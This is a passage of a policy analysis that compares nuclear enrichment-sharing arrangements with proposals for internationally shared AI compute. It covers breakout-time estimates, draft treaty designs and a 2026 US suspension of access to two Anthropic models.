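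Belfield argues that such a refusal would be effective because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state cannot usefully stockpile them. For the same reason, nobody could closely copy the IAEA fuel bank using chips. The bank's 90 tonnes of uranium will still be useful in twenty years, whereas a warehouse of chips would lose most of its value before anyone needed it. A compute guarantee would instead have to promise computing time or a place in the queue for new chips, so it would depend on the supplier keeping its promise in a crisis.

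**The Intelsat model.** William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar set out the historical case in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture of the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and its satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

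Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they got the service, a share of the profits, free access to the technical information and the right to run their own ground stations. Eurodif gave its foreign shareholders much less. The United States quickly won favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them later, and the new agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40%. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than communications satellites. They also think the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because companies in allied countries dominate parts of the chip supply chain.

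In the 2026 version, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other states and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Companies' shares would carry no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

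The founders' separate consent could be the only check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted in the vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over two-thirds. Forethought's outline of the project requires the founders' consent, but the draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote.

Under the draft treaty, a member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much AI research. Countries outside the project that stayed below the same limit could buy access to the project's models and would receive part of its profits. Those that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The project's monopoly resembles that of the Atomic Development Authority, but members could still buy advanced chips, as if each state kept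 its centrifuges and promised not to enrich above a certain level. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so it would raise the highest level of AI capability while limiting who could reach it.

Half of the project's chips would be on American soil, so Forethought adds two protections against seizure by the host. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could use them. Partners in an enrichment plant have nothing comparable, since they cannot switch off the centrifuges after the host has expelled them. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals of this kind, including Belfield's, depend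 on tools that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need, such as enforcement built into chips.

Abecassis and colleagues use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have good researchers, data and some compute, but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that pooling would save money because training a model costs the same however many countries share it, although the cost of running it rises with the number of users. They project that the most expensive cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. They also fear that countries relying on American or Chinese models could lose access or have to accept worse terms, much as Urenco's founders feared depending on the United States for fuel.

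Urenco's founders, however, had their own centrifuges, while the bridge powers would have to buy American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues concede. Washington could therefore still stop the project from growing. The proposal also relied on five large European data centres, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that nobody had begun building these by June 2026. It puts the American share of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 at about 75%, and the European Union's at less than 5%.

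Phillips-Robins and his co-authors want a coalition of democracies, including the United States, whose members would speed up permits for one another's investments, secure the supply of critical minerals and do safety research together. Each country would still build up its own data centres, so the plan would coordinate national capacity rather than share it.

**Governed compute pools.** Gomes worries that restricting access to AI models will push users towards unmonitored ones, and that poorer countries will be left dependent on foreign providers. Gomes mentions the compute pools only once, as something a state could lose after serious or repeated violations, and does not specify who would own them or how they would operate. Gomes describes the rest of the system in more detail. New AI chips would contain tamper-resistant verification hardware, which would produce a signed record of every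 large training run and check in regularly with a licensing body. Another rule would tie the most capable models to approved installations, to prevent copying.

An international body similar to the IAEA would oversee these records, and regional organisations such as the African Union could carry out local checks. A state that broke the rules would first face closer monitoring, then suspension of its certification, and then export controls. Gomes also wants development banks to help pay for monitored chips in public services. A country that joined would therefore gain computing capacity and give up only some secrecy. Similarly, a country can qualify for the IAEA fuel bank without giving up enrichment.

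### How long a breakout would take

For AI, breakout time is the time from a decision to break the rules to having the forbidden capability. The formula for enrichment carries over with one change:

*breakout time = preparation time + (operations needed ÷ operations the available chips can perform per year)*

Suppose several countries share 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the figure Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, would take them about 290 days. A member that left the arrangement with 10,000 chips it had kept at home would need about eight years for the same run.

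This is not an especially large cluster. By December 2025, one site in Texas was running an estimated 100,000 chips of a newer and faster type, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But few other countries have anything similar. Abecassis and colleagues use figures showing that in October 2025 the known clusters of the six G7 countries other than the United States were together equivalent to 79,000 H100s. Even working as one machine, those clusters would have needed a year.

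Eight years would be ample warning if the number of operations stayed the same. But developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation. If the computation needed halves every year, a run begun three years later takes an eighth as many operations, and the 10,000 chips can finish it in about one year. The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Time for the computation needed to halve | Time for 10,000 chips to finish a run begun three years later |
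|---|---|
| It never halves | 7.9 years |
| 12 months | 1 year |
| 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 6 to 7 weeks |

Halving once a year is a cautious assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, collects three estimates that put the halving time between six and eight months. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives about two months. After three years at that rate, the 10,000 chips would finish in a quarter of an hour, which is implausibly fast and a good reason not to project the rate that far ahead.

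All these estimates are shaky. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. In that case, a state that left a shared project would need the improved data to benefit fully, and the remaining members might be able to withhold it.

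If the compute needed for training halved every year, a state that planned its departure would finish soonest by waiting about two and a half years for better methods and then training for about 17 months, for a total of just under four years. A host that seized all 100,000 chips would need 290 days to train at the outset, but only 36 days if it acted three years later. If it also obtained the weights of a finished model in usable form, it would not need to train at all.

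The separative work needed to enrich uranium does not shrink in this way. By the Princeton figure, producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 4,700 SWU, and it will take the same amount in ten years if the plant leaves the same share of uranium-235 in its tails. Better centrifuges do the work faster, just as better chips speed up training, but they do not reduce the amount of work. Negotiators with Iran could therefore expect a limit on centrifuges to mean much the same at the end of the agreement as at the beginning, whereas a limit on chips or operations would grow weaker every year.

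Forethought's proposal would let the project change its 10²⁷ limit as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, after three years the limit would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁶ to cover the same capability, and inspectors would have to monitor data centres an eighth of the size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, would instead restrict some of the research that makes training more efficient. Checking compliance would mean monitoring what scientists work on. The consultants of 1946 expected people to find such monitoring obnoxious even for research on the atomic bomb.

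Preparation could also be much quicker for compute than for enrichment. A newcomer to enrichment has typically needed 15 to 20 years to reach a pilot plant. According to figures in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), builders have put up a frontier data centre in about four months, and the fastest planned one on the scale of a gigawatt (the output of a large reactor) will take 12 months. A state can build that quickly only if someone sells it the chips, so for a state that starts with nothing, control over chip sales matters more than construction time.

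In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of a pause in AI development. When the pause begins, a rival is six months behind the leading country and would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so two years later the rival would need only 5.74 months. In Gan's main example, the pause can hold for 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These figures are only illustrative because Gan takes the main inputs from a fictional scenario. A real state could benefit both from having more chips, like the rival in this model, and from needing fewer operations, like the state in the worked example.

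How much a shorter breakout time matters depends on what the other countries fear. Sastry and colleagues point out that, over time, reaching a given capability takes less compute while staying at the frontier takes more. If the other countries fear that one state will overtake the rest, a shared project that keeps training larger models could stay ahead of a former member with 10,000 chips. If they fear a particular capability, such as helping someone design a dangerous virus, the former member will eventually reach it, however far ahead the project is.

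## What the nuclear record predicts for shared compute

The history of enrichment supports five predictions about shared compute that events could prove wrong. Governments' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 provides an early test of each.

| Prediction | Nuclear experience behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| States will join shared compute that adds to their own capacity more readily than schemes that replace it | Urenco's partners have plants at home; no state gave its plants to an international owner | Governments accept limits on national data centres in return for a share |
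| Hosts will keep effective control | France refused fuel to Iran, a part-owner of Eurodif | Partners keep a service running against the host's wishes |
| A small emergency reserve will change few decisions | No state is known to have used the IAEA bank or cancelled a plant because of it | A government drops plans for its own capacity because a reserve exists |
| Offers made before a state builds will do better than later ones | Iran offered to stop at one cascade in 2005 and had 125 by 2025 | States with little compute refuse as firmly as states with a lot |
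| Governments will cite a supplier's cut-off for decades | Iranian officials still cite Eurodif | Governments stop mentioning a cut-off once service returns |

### Eighteen days without two models

Most of these predictions can be tested against an event that began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

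Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safety restrictions. The company thought this one was minor and said that other public models could find the same software flaws.

Allies got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The European Union had to negotiate with the White House rather than with the company, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU's own cybersecurity agency was among the users that lost access.

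In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some American firms it considered "trusted" (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable worldwide. Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

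### Joint projects that add capacity

European governments have joined several shared computing projects, none of which is known to require a member to limit its own data centres. The oldest is EuroHPC, a public-private network of supercomputers with 38 participating countries and a budget of €8.2 billion. Canada agreed to join in autumn 2026 (TechSpot, *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance*, 2026). In September, 19 EU countries launched a joint industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion (Krempl, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, 2026).

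The largest plan is for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission offered companies €10 billion to build them and hoped to attract another €20 billion of private money (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, found that only about €1 billion had been committed, and the chips will still be American. If companies build all seven, Europe will gain at least 700,000 chips. For comparison, Abecassis and colleagues put American AI compute in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

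The project closest to Urenco is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French president's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a research laboratory that will pool public computing capacity and private investment. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026). The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 and work on frontier models, to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Members appear to be contributing time on public machines while keeping the machines themselves, so a government that quarrelled with the others would still have its own computers.

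Governments were also paying for national schemes. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) surveyed public compute programmes, including research facilities in Britain and the United States, vouchers for commercial computing in India, and data centres owned by Chinese cities. Most of the programmes served researchers. They warned that vouchers do not reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and that public money can strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

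All this fits the first prediction, but it was an easy test. No government is publicly known to have accepted a cap on national compute in return for a share, but none is known to have been formally offered that deal. EU countries also have a common budget and long practice at joint projects, so joining is easy for them. A harder test would be an American offer of guaranteed access to the best models for countries that agreed not to train their own. If several European governments accepted, the prediction would be wrong.

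These projects may also be too small to change anyone's dependence. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes that the American company Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026. That is more than three and a half times the gigafactory plan's combined public and private funding, and Meta's models still trailed the leaders. TechSpot quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as saying that cooperation between Canada and Europe would not help without "massive buildouts" while the United States was building clusters that each use a gigawatt of power.

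### Who controls a data centre

The host of an enrichment plant is easy to identify. Eurodif's machines were in France, French police guarded them, and the plant's operator was subject to French law. But three governments may each have some control over an AI service: the one where the data centre is located, the one that licenses exports of the chips, and the one whose law binds the company that owns the model.

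The order to Anthropic covered people by nationality, wherever they were, and Anthropic obeyed because it is an American firm. The location of the servers made no difference. Shamir had argued that Europe could gain leverage by hosting data centres that American developers need, since Washington would then hesitate to cut Europe off. A reader replied beneath the article that the United States could still cut off access even if Europe hosted every server, because legal control over a company "travels with the company". The June episode supports the reader's point. Hosting might still give the United States more to lose from a cut-off, which is the more modest part of Shamir's argument.

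Control over chip exports gives Washington a second source of leverage. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. Shamir points out that the rule divided the EU, with most of western Europe in the top tier and much of eastern Europe in the one below. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect, and turned to individual deals. The same month the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and run with American partners. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

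The Emirates will therefore host a great deal of computing power but still need American permission to renew it. This is nearly the reverse of Eurodif, where the host had the technology and the foreign shareholders depended on it. The second prediction should therefore be that control belongs to the government with legal power over the supplier, which may not be the host. No host has yet seized a foreign-owned data centre. One that did would have working chips for a few years, along with any model weights it managed to copy.

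Even the United States worries about suppliers controlling how it uses AI. DW reported that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Foreign governments have more reason than the Pentagon to worry about limits set by an American company, since they have no legal power over it.

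### Would a reserve have helped in June?

There is no compute equivalent of the IAEA fuel bank, so the third prediction has had no direct test. In the cut-off, users lost two particular models but no chips, so a reserve of spare chips would not have helped them. A useful reserve would need a copy of the model's weights, held where the supplier's government could not reach it, and enough chips to run it. Anthropic would have had no legal way to allow this under the June order, and the American government would be unlikely to allow it in advance.

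A cheaper reserve could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Shamir estimated that these models were only months behind, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover, was about as capable as Fable. Most users could therefore switch, much as most buyers of reactor fuel have been able to find another seller. Shamir expected only modest economic harm in the short run, except in cybersecurity, where defenders need the best model available to find weaknesses before attackers do.

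Prominent Europeans responded by asking for their own capacity. *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), from Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, called for faster investment in research and advanced computing. Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo economic institute, wanted more data centres, chip factories and power supply. President Emmanuel Macron told the G7 summit that France would not buy such models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". These reactions fit the prediction, but a politician who wants a domestic industry would say the same whether or not a reserve could have helped.

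### Whether early offers do better

If the timing of an offer decided whether states accepted it, Europe should be receptive, because it has built so little compute of its own. Permits alone often take more than 48 months for a European data centre, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*. A credible promise of access to American models would therefore reach European governments before they had spent most of the money for their own data centres.

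Washington has made no such promise, and refused Britain's request for a much smaller one. Shamir notes that the EU got access to Mythos about two months after Anthropic first shared it with selected American organisations. He thinks European leaders should have negotiated early access long before. The Decoder reported that some European experts wanted huge joint investment, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

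The limited evidence counts slightly against the fourth prediction. Having few chips has not made European governments content to rely on someone else's, just as having no centrifuges did not make Saudi Arabia or South Korea willing to renounce enrichment. Trust seems to matter at least as much as existing capacity. European governments would have accepted an American guarantee more readily on 11 June than on 13 June, although their capacity had not changed.

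### How long governments will remember

After six months, it is too early to know whether governments will cite the cut-off for decades, but they began citing it at once. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a significant step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners and called the episode another sign that Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to Euronews (2026). Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, compared the cut-off to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

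By July the Commission was presenting gigafactories as a "strategic necessity", and McNeil linked the urgency to fears that foreign governments could use technology as a weapon against Europeans. But the EU had already planned five such sites in 2025, so the cut-off cannot have been the original reason. It is similarly hard to tell how much Eurodif shaped Iran's decision, because a government that already wants its own plant can use an old grievance to justify it.

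Governments can also remember a cut-off without acting on it. Shamir still cited the Diffusion Rule in June 2026, 13 months after its withdrawal, but found that Europe had done little about the dependence it exposed. Meanwhile, the EU had scaled down its gigafactory plans and repeatedly delayed a law meant to speed up data-centre construction. The fifth prediction would fail if European governments stop mentioning June 2026 by about 2030. A weaker result, in which they keep mentioning it but buy American models as before, seems quite likely.

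### How compute differs from reactor fuel

These tests assume that states treat compute roughly as they treated enrichment. In several respects they have reason not to.

**Compute has more uses than enriched uranium.** Enriched uranium has one large civilian use, and a country without an enrichment plant can still buy fuel and run reactors. Chips can serve hospitals, banks, laboratories and armies. This range of uses makes it easier to recruit members to a joint project, since almost every ministry and company can expect to benefit. It also makes it much harder to persuade countries to give up national capacity, because a country that agreed not to build large data centres might be giving up part of its future economy.

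**Companies own most AI compute.** States own most of the world's enrichment capacity, directly or through companies they control, so ministers could negotiate over sharing their own plants. Pooling AI chips is harder because governments usually have to buy them, subsidise them or compel their owners. The rental market partly offsets this, since AI companies already lease capacity to competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use a cluster belonging to its rival xAI, according to Shamir. A group of governments could also rent capacity if it could afford the price.

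**Scarcity makes guaranteed compute more valuable but sharing harder.** Most buyers of reactor fuel could find another supplier, so guarantees interested them little. AI developers are short of chips, and in March 2026 Anthropic had to tighten limits for paying customers at busy hours. A guaranteed share of compute would be worth more than a guaranteed share of fuel ever was. But owners are reluctant to share chips they are short of themselves, and members of a pool would have to agree on who waits when demand exceeds supply. On balance, scarcity makes sharing harder, because somebody has to contribute compute before a pool can guarantee any.

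**Compute is expensive.** Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, so cheaper enrichment only slightly lowers a country's power bill. A frontier training run costs far more than most countries could pay alone, which makes a joint project easier to justify. But the expense also makes a compute reserve harder to fund than a fuel bank. A year of Anthropic's rent to xAI would come to $15 billion, a hundred times what donors gave for the IAEA bank and its running costs.

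**Chips go out of date.** A reserve of chips would need replacing every few years, and each replacement would give members an occasion to quarrel or leave. This is a serious handicap for a fuel-bank arrangement. It gives a consortium one advantage, because a member that left with its chips would soon need new ones, and its former partners might be able to stop it from getting them. By contrast, a state that seized a centrifuge plant could run it for many years. Better training methods would offset part of the consortium's advantage.

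**People use compute every day.** A reactor normally runs for a year or more between refuellings, so a government has time to find another supplier. Anthropic's customers lost access to their models on the day the order arrived. Governments will therefore find it harder to accept dependence on a foreign data centre than on foreign fuel. But daily use could also build trust faster, because members of a compute pool would see every day whether their partners were keeping their commitments. The IAEA bank can go decades without anyone learning whether Russia would let a shipment through.

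Together, the differences strengthen the first prediction, because states have more to gain from a joint project in compute than in enrichment, and more to lose by giving up their own capacity. The differences weaken the third prediction a little, because even a short interruption could do harm, and a small reserve for hospitals or cyber-defence might be worth its cost.

### The case against the nuclear model

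AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that the comparison itself is misleading. It responds to people such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have cited the IAEA as an example for AI, and makes three objections.

First, AI has wider uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is the bomb, and nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, and most of its military uses, such as logistics and decision support, are not weapons. Keeping AI out of most countries' hands would therefore do far more economic damage than restricting nuclear technology in the same way.

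The article's second objection is that nobody can keep AI's inputs from others. In this account, the nuclear system works as an export cartel for plutonium and enriched uranium, which a state cannot easily get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Companies also want to spread their models widely to make money. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the best hardware achieves little.

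Finally, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes the state's position in the world. AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines and aircraft did. The article says superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but calls the concept unproven. It recommends working through existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union.

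The objection about inputs oversimplifies the nuclear case. Uranium is fairly common, but most states lacked the ability to enrich it. That ability is largely a matter of knowledge, and Kemp found that countries could develop basic centrifuges mostly by themselves. Khan's network spread better designs to several more countries. Nuclear controls did not fully stop enrichment technology from spreading, but they still gave governments years to negotiate, and chips come from fewer suppliers than any of the nuclear goods under export control. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls gain time, so the disagreement is partly about whether that time is useful.

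Events in June 2026 also showed that access to the best models is easy to deny, at least until open models catch up. The US government did it in an afternoon, fearing what a general-purpose commercial product could do in the wrong hands. That fear suggests that governments will treat advanced AI as a security matter even if scholars persuade them that it is not a weapon.

Supporters of the comparison can answer the objection that compute is general-purpose by narrowing what an agreement would share or control. Nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment plants, not all physics research, and a compute agreement could similarly cover only the largest training runs. But this answer gets weaker as methods improve, because smaller runs can then be dangerous. The ease of copying model weights is a worse problem for the comparison. The critics are right about this, and nothing in the nuclear record shows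 how to manage it.

They are also largely right that AI lacks a clear threshold. Nuclear latency is a matter of degree, and negotiators with Iran spent years haggling over months of breakout time, but they all agreed that they were trying to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. Governments have not agreed on which AI capability to prevent, so they cannot define a comparable breakout time for AI.

Even someone who rejects the IAEA as a template for AI can learn from how governments behaved when another country offered to supply something they could have made themselves. That behaviour depended on rivalry, pride, distrust and price, none of which is unique to uranium. The proposed alternatives to the IAEA also don't address the problem of depending on another country's supply. A standards body could have judged whether Fable's safeguards were adequate, but it could not have kept the model running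 in London or Paris.

### Design features the record favours

| Feature | Supporting case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put data centres in several member states and let members keep their own | Urenco has lasted since 1970 with plants in all its founding states | Every host keeps the means to break away |
| Require common consent before technology leaves the group | Urenco's Joint Committee must agree unanimously on transfers | A veto restrains nobody if the partners do not want to use it, as with Britain's request for submarine fuel |
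| Prepare a second supplier before a crisis | Ukraine could turn to Urenco and Westinghouse in 2022 | Preparation took decades for fuel assemblies, and AI has very few makers of advanced chips |
| Give a neutral official the power to release supplies | The IAEA's director general can approve a request without a Board vote | Russia and China could still block the route, and a government could still give orders to an AI company |
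| Keep sensitive technology in a separate company | ETC supplies centrifuges to Urenco and Orano without handing over the designs | Operators still learn from use, and a single theft of model weights would be enough |
| Offer similar states similar terms | The Emirates gave up enrichment with a right to seek revision if a neighbour got a better deal | One concession can spread to every other member |

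Most of these features protect members against being cut off, and few prevent a member from misusing what it has. Governments have usually joined to protect their supply, so few will probably join an arrangement that only restrains them. Supply guarantees can be part of what a government receives in return for accepting restraint, as the reactors at Barakah were for the Emirates.

The two aims conflict most sharply over model weights. A consortium would want complete copies of its best model running in several countries so that no single host could shut it down. But each copy is another target for thieves, and a departing member could take one with it. Forethought's plan to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also let a large enough minority stop the service by withholding its pieces. Urenco faced a milder version of this choice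 after Khan's theft. Concentrating its technology in ETC made another theft harder but left every plant dependent on one supplier.
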